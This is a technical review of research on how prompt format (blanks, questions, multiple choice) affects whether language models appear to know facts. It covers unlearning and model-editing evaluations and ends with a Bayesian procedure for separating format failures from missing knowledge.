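These delays are weaker evidence for separate storage than they may seem, because the test can count a fact as missing for other reasons. The threshold of 0.6 applies to the probability of the reference answer, which depends on answer mass. If a model puts only half its probability on cities after "The capital city of France is", the fact counts as absent even if Paris gets all of that half. Unfinished sentences can continue in many ways, and they had the lowest share of facts present on time. When Elhelo and colleagues raised the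 threshold to 0.8, this format never became ready, which suggests that other continuations took much of the probability.

Elhelo and colleagues read the probability after "Answer:", so lost answer mass is a less likely explanation for the result with the written blank. It also means that the 47.4% does not measure how the model would have scored directly after the underscores.

Facts that were present for unfinished sentences appeared on time in other formats in 62% to 94% of cases. Facts present in either kind of multiple-choice item did so in 3% to 42% of cases, leaving out true/false statements as the second format. A model that can pick Paris out of four cities may have learned the fact too weakly to produce the name unaided, which could happen even with a single store for the fact. But the test used the earliest appearance in any other format, so a model that recognized the answer in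 a multiple-choice item was also expected to produce it.

The definition of readiness is also lenient. A format counted as ready once a quarter of the facts were present in it, although the model may still have been learning the format. From then on, any fact present in another format but missing from this one counted as evidence against a shared store of facts, and a fact that appeared one checkpoint late counted as much as one that never appeared. The results show that the probability of an answer often rises at different times in different formats, but they do not show why.

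### How much depends on the combination of fact and format

Elhelo and colleagues also analysed the log-probabilities statistically. For each checkpoint, they split the log-probability of the correct first token into five parts:

ln P = overall mean + fact + format + interaction + paraphrase

The fact part is high for facts that the model answers well in every format, and the format part is high for formats that suit all facts. The interaction is what remains for a particular fact in a particular format, such as an unusually low score for the capital of France in written blanks. With a single store and equally good access to every fact, the interaction should be zero. The shares of the variance changed considerably during training:

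| Checkpoint | Format | Fact | Interaction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About step 14,000 | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of the main pretraining stage | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Final model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint. In the final model, for which Elhelo and colleagues left out unfinished sentences, format alone had little effect on average. The choice of paraphrase within a format explained more of the variance than the fact did.

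If a format lowered the answer mass by the same factor for every fact, it would subtract the same number of nats from each log-probability, and the analysis would assign the effect to the format part. A uniform reduction therefore can't explain the 23% interaction, so the format's effect must vary from fact to fact.

The interaction need not come from storage. Each relation had its own paraphrases, so if the fill-in-the-blank sentence for official languages in one format made a different continuation more likely, all 46 language facts would score low in that format, and this would appear as interaction in the analysis.

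Guessing can also produce an interaction. Suppose a known fact has a probability near 1 in every format, while an unknown one has 0.5 as a true/false statement and 0.001 as an open question. The two formats then differ by about 6.2 nats for the unknown fact and by almost nothing for the known one, even with a single store. Elhelo and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the chance level from each probability. Without this correction, the interaction was 41%. But the correction turns a probability at chance into zero, which has no logarithm, so they added 0.0000001 to every value. An item at chance then has a loss of 16.1 nats, and a few such items could account for a good part of the remaining interaction.

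### Disabling one fact in one format

The second investigation looked inside four finished models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and of neurons in the layers that process each position. They dropped the unfinished sentence, which does not suit chat models, and added questions that need two facts. For each fact and format, they trained a mask that chooses which components belong to the set. The training rewarded sets that passed three tests, here for the capital of France and open questions:

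- **Necessity.** Switching off the set should lower the probability of "Paris" after the question to chance level.
- **Sufficiency.** The researchers replace "France" in the question with meaningless letters, so the model can no longer tell which country they mean. They then copy in the set's activity from a run with the original question. This should bring "Paris" back.
- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect the capital of France in other formats, or other countries' capitals in open questions.

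Another term in the training objective kept the sets small. The researchers then tested each set on two paraphrases not used in the search.

Their main example was the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off a set reduced accuracy on the set's own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. Results were similar for the other models and relations. In one exception, copying the set for written blanks in Gemma-2-27B also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

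The researchers had not allowed sets for the same fact to overlap. When they lifted this rule, two sets for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. Random sets from the same layers would share 0.4%, so the sets had a small common core.

These results are less vulnerable to lost answer mass than the training curves, because Elhelo and colleagues measured accuracy and accepted differences in spacing and capitalization, as well as short detours such as "Hmm, Paris". But the answer had to appear within three tokens, so a model that started to write "The capital city of France is Paris" would count as wrong. For questions and blanks, the search also only had to lower the probability of the right answer, not make the model give a different one. Some sets may therefore have changed how the model begins its reply to a particular item.

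### Separate storage or separate access

Elhelo and colleagues use the specificity results to argue against another possibility, that the model stores each fact once and has separate machinery for retrieving facts in each format. If it did, damage to the machinery for open questions should affect every fact in open questions, and damage to the store should affect the fact in every format. They saw neither effect. They add that machinery which serves only one fact in one format contains information about that fact, so their conclusion holds whether or not one calls it storage.

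The argument rules out machinery that works the same way for all facts, but a single store with many separate connections would also fit the data. The training penalised any set that affected other formats, so the search was biased against finding a shared store, if there was one. The difference matters to a tester because a better prompt may bring out a fact if only the connection is weak, but if the model has no copy for that format, it has to learn the fact again.

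Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this more directly by controlling what a model learns. They trained two copies of the small model Pythia-410M on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B." Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all of them statements. These are the shares of new capitals that each copy produced correctly:

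| Prompt | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy was trained on any of the new facts in the last three forms, so neither could have stored a separate version of the facts for those forms. The second copy had learned how to answer after a colon from other facts, which did not have to be true. Earlier training that paired every country with another country's capital still raised the average for the two colon prompts from 1.2% to 68.1%, and training on currencies raised it to 94.4%.

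The failures also appeared when Jang and colleagues checked whether the correct capital ranked first among 2,000 candidates, so lost answer mass doesn't fully explain them. As the statement-only copy learned the new facts, the gap in this measure between the statement prompt and the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", grew towards 100 points. Such a failure adds to the knowledge term of the two-part loss even though the model produced the fact after "is", so a large knowledge term doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the fact.

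To find the cause, Jang and colleagues ran the list prompt but replaced the model's hidden state directly before the answer with the one from the statement prompt, "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so the replacement did not simply supply the answer.

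Most of the effect came from a single direction in the hidden state. Jang and colleagues calculated it from the difference between prompts such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", which don't involve capitals. Adding this direction raised accuracy on the list prompt to 92.1%. That one adjustment recovered hundreds of facts suggests the model does not need a separate copy of each fact for each format.

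The experiment shows that a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it in one format. However, it used small models and invented facts that each appeared in only one form. Text on the internet states the capital of France in many forms, and a large model could learn partly separate versions of the fact from them. Pretraining also affects retrieval. The statement-only version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3% of the list prompts without help.

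*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers more limited evidence for shared content. The researchers asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to name a country's continent as a noun ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or an arbitrary code defined in the prompt. A change to the part of the hidden state that represents the continent carried over from nouns to adjectives, but not to arbitrary codes. Nouns and adjectives are closely related words, and the researchers estimated that part of the hidden state from only six questions, so the result may not extend to formats as different as a blank and a multiple-choice item.

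Together, these experiments make it likely that a model's representation of a fact can have both parts shared across formats and parts specific to one format. No one has measured how large each part is in a frontier model.

### Damaged models that keep the answer but lose the template

Formats can also be compared by damaging a model. If each format had its own copy of a fact, random damage should sometimes destroy the copy for a simple format but not the one for a more demanding format. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They added random noise, deleted random weights, neurons or layers, and applied three compression methods that developers use.

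The models answered 16 sets of short questions, from capital cities to arithmetic, in four formats. In the first, the researchers compared the likelihoods the models assigned to listed answers. In the others, the models wrote the answer alone, in JSON, or twice with a comma in between. A written response counted as correct only if both its format and its answer were right.

Wang and Bagci described the decline with one formula:

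remaining ability = e^(−*n* × *h*)

Here *h* is the strength of the damage, and *n* is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format. They measured ability relative to the undamaged model, after a correction for guessing. Under random damage, the typical fragility was 1.5 times as high for the bare answer as for choosing among candidates, 2.5 times for JSON and 8 times for the answer written twice. When they ignored the template and checked only whether the response contained the right answer, the ratios shrank to 1.45, 1.64 and 1.93. If damage leaves a model with 80% of its ability to choose, these ratios imply the following:

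| Format | Ability left, template required | Ability left, content only |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 72% | 72% |
| JSON | 57% | 69% |
| Answer written twice | 17% | 65% |

Most of the apparent loss in the last row comes from failures to follow the template. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the errors on the answer-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct answer. Damaged models gave the correct bare answer for 69% of the items they failed in this format, but they succeeded in this format on only 1% to 4% of the items they failed as bare answers.

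Separate copies would not be expected to produce such a lopsided result, but part of it follows from the task, because a model that writes an answer twice also has to write it once. The scoring may also have been generous, since it counted any mention of the right answer. The demands of each template do not fully explain the order. JSON requires more exact tokens than the answer-twice format, yet it survived longer, and four preregistered explanations failed to account for this.

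Among facts that the undamaged model knew, those with rare answers tended to disappear first when the model was damaged. The effect was similar in every written format (a bare answer, JSON or the answer twice), so a fact's resistance to damage depends partly on something its formats have in common.

In Wang and Bagci's study, the sum of a task effect and a format effect explained a median of 89% of the variance in (log) fragility, which leaves little for an interaction between task and format to explain. This is consistent with the 23% that Elhelo and colleagues found, because their interaction concerns single facts, while Wang and Bagci averaged over 300 items per task. Wang and Bagci included no written blanks, and their clearest results apply only to short answers. For one compression method, GPTQ, the order in which tasks were affected also differed between models.

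### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Undamaged models can also fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They used two prompts to check whether a model had stored a fact. One gave the original article text up to the answer for the model to continue, and the other added a question after the same text. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right in more than half of its gradable responses to either prompt. It counted as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the article text. Two of these questions followed the article's order and two reversed it, as in "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", where the answer is Oasis.

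GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without intermediate reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

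The definitions widen the gap, because a fact counted as encoded after one success but did not count as known if the model failed any of four questions. The article text, which averaged about 100 words, may also have helped a model infer an answer it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, but they judged encoding by the models' responses and did not examine the models' internals.

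Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two phrasings of the questions in any of 104 comparisons, whereas paraphrases explained 39% of the variance in Elhelo and colleagues' data. The results are compatible, because Calderon and colleagues graded written answers and compared the overall distributions of scores. A paraphrase can change the log-probability of one answer considerably without changing the written answer, or help one fact and hurt another so that the overall distribution stays the same. Both of Calderon and colleagues' phrasings were also questions, so their comparison does not cover a change of format.

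When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions did not require several steps of logic, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helped the models recall facts they had already stored.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This text contains no facts, yet accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra computation seems to make some facts easier to retrieve.

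Related facts helped more than filler text of similar length. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. The researchers then took the facts about other kings that the model had listed in its own reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt. This time the model named the right king. Recalling related facts can also mislead the model when some of them are false. On the first set of questions, the model answered correctly in 41.4% of cases when its reasoning contained only correct facts, and in 26.4% when at least one fact was false.

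*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and found that by default they do not reason in the most effective way for recalling facts. Further training on factual questions improved their recall of stored facts.

Elhelo and colleagues switched off the set of components specific to a fact and format in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy fell by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they then switched off whichever other format's set did the most harm. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning. This suggests that when the model reasons, it can reach a fact through components that normally serve other formats. But it also generates up to 200 tokens with the components switched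 off, which gives the damage more chances to cause an error, so part of the larger loss may be unrelated to the other formats' knowledge.

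## Tests of models whose knowledge has been removed or edited

When a model gives "Paris" a low probability, a tester rarely has independent evidence of whether it knows the capital of France. Researchers who remove or edit a model's knowledge have more evidence, because they know which facts they tried to change and can compare the changed model with the original. Many of them use the probability of the reference answer to check whether the change worked, so their results also show how the change affects that probability in different formats.

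*Unlearning* is further training that aims to remove chosen information, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a model without retraining it from scratch. It should make the model unable to supply the targeted facts without affecting its knowledge of other facts.

### Reductions that depend on the format

Ye and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of 200 well-known people, such as the writer Stephen King, from two chat models. One method, refusal training, trains the model to answer questions about a person with a reply such as "I don't know". Another, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to increase its loss on ordinary text about the person.

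The researchers then measured the probability of the correct answer in four formats, including a question that asks for the answer one character at a time. These are the averages for Llama3-8B-Instruct, with the relative change in brackets:

| Format | Original model | After refusal training | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 46.1% | 19.3% (−58.12%) | 26.5% (−42.47%) |
| Written blank | 77.5% | 51.1% (−34.03%) | 39.5% (−48.95%) |
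| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 67.4% (−5.67%) | 57.2% (−20.03%) |
| Answer spelled out | 42.5% | 34.3% (−19.23%) | 36.3% (−14.62%) |

The original model gave the answer more probability with a written blank than with a question. This may be because a chat model often replies to a question in a full sentence, whereas an instruction to fill a blank calls for a single word. The cleanest comparisons are between the multiple-choice items and the blanks, and between the spelled-out answers and the questions, because the two formats in each pair cover the same facts.

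Ye and colleagues describe two types of failure. In *cross-task transfer failure*, the effect of unlearning weakens as the test format differs more from the training format. Refusal training, which used questions, worked best on questions, less well on blanks and hardly at all on multiple choice. In *unseen token generalization failure*, the effect weakens when the answer consists of tokens that the training never suppressed. Gradient ascent on text about King lowers the probability of "1947" as his year of birth, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of the letter "A", which may be the label for 1947 in a multiple-choice item.

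A fall in one format may therefore mean that a string was suppressed, not that the fact was lost. If the model had lost King's year of birth, it could only guess the right label in multiple choice. Guessing makes the percentages harder to compare, because with four options it would still give the right label a probability of about 25%. The multiple-choice figure could therefore fall by at most 65%, but it fell by only 5.67%. Multiple choice may also remain easy because the model only has to recognise the answer, or because some of its components support a fact in only one format.

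Ye and colleagues propose a method that instead changes the model's internal representation of the person, so that the model treats a mention of King as referring to somebody else. It lowered the probability by 71.47% on questions, 59.62% on blanks and 24.50% on multiple choice. These reductions are larger than those of the other methods, but they still differ greatly between formats.

### Where the lost probability goes

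Lowering the probability of the reference answer raises the probability of other strings, some of which may also be correct. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that two common unlearning methods at first shift probability from the target answer to rephrasings of it, which the paper calls the squeezing effect. In *ReLearn* (2025), suppressing the most probable token at first made the next most probable ones more likely, and these could also reveal the information. Continued training suppressed these too and spread the probability over random tokens.

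Suppose that, for King's profession, a model gives "author" a probability of 0.60 and "writer" 0.10. After unlearning, it gives "author" 0.05 and "writer" 0.50. The total probability of a correct answer has only dropped from 0.70 to 0.55, but the loss on the reference answer "author" has risen by 2.5 nats, which looks like successful removal.

Some researchers use the *truth ratio* to allow for this. As *Opt-Out* (2024) explains, it uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, because earlier training may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording:

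truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased correct answer

Each probability is first adjusted for length. For one-token answers, lowering the probabilities of all the answers by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of wrong to correct. If the correct paraphrase has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers average 0.06, the ratio is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 if refusals cut both to a tenth of their original values.

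Researchers have tested such scores on models whose training data they controlled. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 30 models trained on the target data with 30 trained without it. It rates each score by the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of models, one from each group, so guessing would give 0.5. The probability of the answer reached 0.816 and the truth ratio 0.947. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) likewise rates raw probability as only moderately reliable and the truth ratio as better at separating the two kinds of model.

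The truth ratio does not always work better than raw probability, however. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) used a model that processes images and text, and found that raw probability separated the groups better than the truth ratio, while a cloze score did relatively poorly. In the study with 30 models per group, the truth ratio was slightly more robust than raw probability when the researchers compressed unlearned models (0.996 against 0.924, where 1 is best), but much less robust when further training let the models relearn the removed data (0.234 against 0.642). Using a ratio can cancel a loss of probability shared by the correct and wrong answers, but it also adds noise from the wrong answers.

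### Unlearning a scientific claim

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026), Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested whether unlearning removes a claim or only the items used in the training. They used GPT-5 to extract claims from research papers and write eight items about each claim, two in each of four formats: multiple-choice questions, true/false statements, sentences with a blank, and assertion–reason items. In the last format, the model must judge whether two statements are true and whether the second explains the first.

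The researchers divided the items into two sets about the same claims, trained a model to unlearn one set, and tested it on both. They also tested it on claims from other papers that it was supposed to retain. One of their methods combines gradient ascent on the targeted items with ordinary training on retained ones. After OLMo-3-7B-Instruct unlearned the first set of computer science items with this method, it had these error rates:

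| Format | Items used for unlearning | Other items on the same claims | Claims from other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| True/false | 67.3% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Written blank | 38.6% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Assertion–reason | 50.6% | 17.6% | 32.8% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns but leave most of the knowledge of the claim intact. The true/false results support this especially well. A model that had lost the claims would have to guess and get about half the statements wrong in each set, but this model got 68 of 101 wrong in one set and none of 101 wrong in the other.

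The sample items pair one true statement with one false one, which suggests a possible cause. If the first set contained mostly true statements and the second mostly false ones, a model that had only learned to avoid the word "True" would produce this pattern. Unlearning the second set gave the reverse result, with error rates of 49.5% on that set and 1.0% on the first.

Paul and colleagues report that damage to the claims and background facts the model was supposed to keep was greatest on blanks and least on multiple choice. Across three methods and both training sets, the error rate for claims from other papers was 8.7% to 26.0% on blanks and no more than 4.2% on multiple choice. But blanks had the highest error rate of the four formats in only three of these six runs.

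The other evidence comes from background facts in the same papers as the targeted claims. There were only 11 blanks, and the models got 9 to 11 of them wrong. The results by format leave out the original model, which failed to give an exact match on 69 of the 418 background items (16.5%), so it could have already missed all 11 blanks.

It is hard to tell whether the errors on blanks come from lost knowledge or lost answer mass, because the researchers did not measure the probability of the answer after the blank. Each blank came with two options in brackets, and the model wrote its choice. Exact-match scoring counts a wrong option, a correct option in different words and a reply that names neither option as the same error. In one sample item, an option reads "substantial projection" but the reference answer is only "substantial", so a model that copied the correct option in full would fail.

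Someone guessing between two options would get five or six of 11 blanks wrong. Nine or more errors therefore suggest a mismatch in wording or a problem with the items in at least some cases. The lower error rates on claims from other papers could result from lost knowledge, a tendency to avoid certain strings, or replies in the wrong form.

Paul and colleagues measured likelihood in a smaller test with 50 open questions about the targeted claims. Unlearning raised the mean loss on the reference answers from 1.39 to 2.59 and the median from 1.37 to 2.19. The mean rose more than the median, so some answers probably became much less likely than the typical one. The test had no questions about retained claims, and a general tendency to avoid answering could also have raised the loss.

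### Scores that supply part of the answer

In unlearning studies, researchers can conclude that a model has lost a fact when only a particular string has been suppressed. The opposite error is common in *model editing*, which replaces or adds a specific fact in a trained model. An edited model may score as if it has learned the new fact when it cannot state that fact unaided.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct questions that a model had answered wrongly, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. When the edited Llama-2-7b-chat wrote its own answers and another model graded them, the average success rate was 38.5%. Little of the gap is due to harder questions, because on ZsRE, a dataset from the earlier studies, the average over three models fell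 from 95.6% with the old scoring to 43.8% with the new.

One cause is *teacher forcing*, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts the next one. Likelihood scoring does this too, but it multiplies the token probabilities, so a low probability for the first token lowers the score for the whole answer. The editing studies instead measured the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly.

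Suppose an edited model gives the four tokens of "Horacio Coppola" probabilities of 0.02, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99. The likelihood of the full name is 0.019, so the model would almost never produce it. But once the tester supplies the first token, the model predicts the other three correctly and scores 75%. Adjusting the likelihood for length also hides the failure, because the adjusted score is the fourth root of 0.019, or 0.37.

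Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. Another part they examined was where the answer ends. Earlier studies had cut the model's text at the length of the reference answer, which a user would not know. These are averages over five editing methods:

| Change in the scoring | Question alone | Question with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From supplied tokens to the model's own | 97.1% to 93.1% | 80.5% to 61.3% |
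| From the reference length to a natural stop | 90.6% to 29.8% | 54.5% to 34.4% |

The two rows use different measures of correctness, so only changes within each row can be compared. Supplied tokens have little effect when the test prompt is identical to the edit prompt, and considerably more when the test prompt also contains instructions. The cut-off has a much larger effect than supplied tokens in the first case and about the same effect in the second.

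Adding instructions also lowered the scores. With supplied tokens, the score for the editing method GRACE fell from 99.8% to 41.2%. This resembles the first pattern in Ye and colleagues' study, because the edit depends partly on the form of the prompt.

The stricter scoring may understate what an edited model knows. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model correctly answered Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, then kept repeating the name. Yang and colleagues list this among the errors that the cut-off conceals. The repetition would be a serious fault in a product, but the name was right. In another example, the model continued "April 1st" with "ends at noon on April 2nd", which makes the answer false. The drop to 29.8% therefore reflects both false statements and failures to stop.

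### Models trained on filtered data

Testing a model in a few formats cannot prove that a fact is gone. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewarded a model for avoiding a list of words associated with each target. This lowered its scores on fill-in-the-blank items and questions, but they could not tell whether the facts were gone or just hard to retrieve. They note that many researchers consider retraining without the targeted data the gold standard, although it is too expensive for the largest models.

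It is feasible to train smaller models with and without certain data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without filtering out biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions.

The correct answer could often be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option was right 46% of the time, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. The researchers made two new versions of the test. The first is still multiple-choice but leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. The second is called a "cloze" version, although it has no blank. The model never sees the list of options, and the tester counts the option with the highest average log-likelihood per token as its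 choice. The researchers removed 197 questions from this version because they make no sense without the list, such as those with the option "Both A and C".

| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Filtered, range of four versions | 34.0–36.8% | 24.4–26.8% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the filtered models scored no better than chance on the cloze version but 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice. The list of options may have let them rule out wrong answers using general knowledge of biology or habits learned from other tests. The cloze version is also harder. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it, which limits how large a difference it can show. A score at chance means that this test can no longer detect the knowledge, but a more sensitive test might.

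Removing the guessable questions may also have removed evidence of the filter's effect. On the removed questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% in multiple choice and the most heavily filtered one scored 49.1%, a larger gap than on the remaining questions. Some of what looked like guessing from the options evidently relied on knowledge that the filter had removed.

The format also affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on the targeted topics. The scrambling method did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better on the cloze version.

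Filtering might also have removed exam questions, so a low score could reflect an unfamiliar format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so lack of practice with multiple choice is an unlikely explanation. They did not run the same check for the cloze version, but its scores depend on how the model ranks the options, so a lower answer mass alone would not have produced the result.

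### What the original model controls for

Comparing a changed model with the original in the same format removes any disadvantage that the format imposes equally on both. In terms of answer mass,

rise in loss = rise in format term + rise in knowledge term

If a written blank leaves answers only 2% of the probability both before and after the intervention, the format term is 3.91 nats in both models and contributes nothing to the rise in loss. The comparison fails when the intervention changes the format term. For example, if a model learns to start half its replies with a refusal, the total probability it gives to answers halves. This adds 0.69 nats to the loss on every answer, including the facts it still knows.

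Testing the model on facts it was supposed to keep can reveal this. For Llama 3, Ye and colleagues report how far the probability of the correct answer fell on both targeted and retained facts. The last column below shows how much further it fell on the targeted ones. For example, after refusal training, the probability was 41.9% of its original value on targeted questions and 51.9% on retained ones, and the first figure is 19% lower than the second.

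| Method and format | Fall on targeted facts | Fall on retained facts | Extra fall on targeted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, question | 58% | 48% | 19% |
| Refusal training, written blank | 34% | 29% | 7% |
| Refusal training, multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent, question | 42% | 8% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent, written blank | 49% | 21% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent, multiple choice | 20% | 8% | 13% |

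Most of the effect of refusal training was not specific to the targeted people. Ye and colleagues saw the model refuse some unrelated questions too, which fits a loss of answer mass. With gradient ascent, the extra fall for targeted people is nearly the same on questions and blanks, so the larger raw fall on blanks seems to come from general damage in that format. The gap between blanks and multiple choice remains after this correction, so it is better evidence than the gap between blanks and questions that gradient ascent suppressed strings.

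The correction is rough because it compares averages over different facts, and because unlearning one person may legitimately affect facts about related people. It also can't detect a change in format behaviour that is limited to the targeted facts. A model that has learned to refuse only questions about Stephen King would give the reference answer a low probability on those questions and a normal one on all others, just as if it had lost the facts about King.

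## How to tell a format failure from missing knowledge

A tester with no earlier version of the model for comparison can still treat a high loss on the reference answer as evidence about whether the model has learned the fact. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a loss would be if the model had learned the fact, compared with if it had not.

### Updating on a high loss

Suppose a tester gives a small model the prompt "The capital city of Australia is ___" and reads the probability of "Canberra" directly after the underscores. The probability is 0.012, a loss of 4.4 nats. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) "Knowing" the capital means here that the model usually names it when the format suits the model. Before the test, the tester thinks there is a 70% chance of that. The tester also assumes that, in this format, the loss is above 4 nats for 30% of the facts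 the model knows and 90% of those it doesn't know. By Bayes' rule,

P(known given high loss) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21 / 0.48 = 0.44

The chance that the model knows the capital has fallen from 0.70 to 0.44, so the test has settled very little. In a format where only 2% of known facts have a loss above 4 nats, the same reading would be much stronger evidence:

P(known given high loss) = (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.014 / 0.284 = 0.05

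In the first format, the tester follows up with the question "What is the capital city of Australia?", and the model writes "Canberra". Suppose it would give that answer 80% of the time if it had learned the capital and 10% of the time if it had not. The correct answer then multiplies the odds that it has learned the capital by 8, which raises the probability from 0.44 (odds of 0.78 to 1) to 0.86 (odds of 6.2 to 1).

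This step assumes that the two results are independent, apart from their shared dependence on whether the model knows the fact. If the model also answered a reworded question correctly, and that result were independent too, the chance that it knows the fact would rise to 0.98. But a model that guessed "Canberra" the first time will probably guess it again, so the second answer adds little evidence. Failures can also be correlated, because a fact that is hard to retrieve in a fill-in-the-blank test may also be hard to retrieve in answer to a question. Different kinds of tests are therefore more informative than several rewordings of one question.

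The assumed 30% is also an average over facts. Elhelo and colleagues found in a variance analysis that a format's effect differs from fact to fact, so the figure may not be accurate for the capital of Australia.

### Checking one low score step by step

The tester can replace many of these assumptions with measurements. The first checks below use output the tester already has, and the later ones require changing the prompt.

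The first step is to list the most probable tokens at the scoring position. For the Australian prompt, these are a full stop (0.47), a line break (0.28) and more underscores (0.14), which suggests a format failure. If "Sydney" and "Melbourne" had come first, the model would have been answering the question, but incorrectly.

The tester then estimates the answer mass by adding up the probabilities of a long list of cities, in all their spellings. The total is 0.02, so the format term is 3.9 nats and the knowledge term only 0.5. If many names have several tokens, the tester can sample continuations instead. About 20 of 1,000 continuations should begin with a city, give or take four or five.

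A tester who compares the loss of whole sentences, such as "The capital city of Australia is Canberra." and the same sentence with "Sydney", should check which tokens cause the difference. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few decisive words, and calculated how much of the difference in perplexity fell on those words. In two grammar tests, the share was at most half, and a model's accuracy did not indicate whether its share was high or low. They reported final full stops separately, because the perplexity of a full stop can indicate whether the model expected the sentence to continue. In a test about stereotypes, the full stops accounted for part of the difference in all four models. These tests did not cover facts such as capitals, but the same check applies. If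 the sentence with "Canberra" has the lower loss mainly because of its full stop, the result is poor evidence that the model knows the capital.

The next step is to rank the reference answer among candidates of the same type. "Canberra" has a tiny probability but still ranks first among cities, ahead of "Sydney" at 0.005. A low rank would suggest that the model lacks the fact, cannot retrieve it with this prompt, or gives a higher probability to another name for the right answer. If some candidates' names are much more common than others, a score that corrects for this makes the ranking fairer.

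The restriction to one type is important. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, score the completion of facts such as "The capital of France is ____" by whether the reference answer or an alias comes first, and also by whether it is in the top five. A top-five score gives credit for near misses, but if the tester applied it to all tokens after the Australian blank, punctuation would take up three of the five places.

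The fourth check is to run control facts in the same format. Suppose 47 of 50 famous capitals, such as Paris and Tokyo, have a loss above 4 nats. The tester's assumption of 30% was then far too low, and 94% is a better estimate. For facts that the model cannot know, the tester invents 50 countries and assigns each a real city as its capital. If 49 of these have a loss above 4 nats, the chance that the model knows the capital of Australia becomes

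(0.7 × 0.94) / (0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.69

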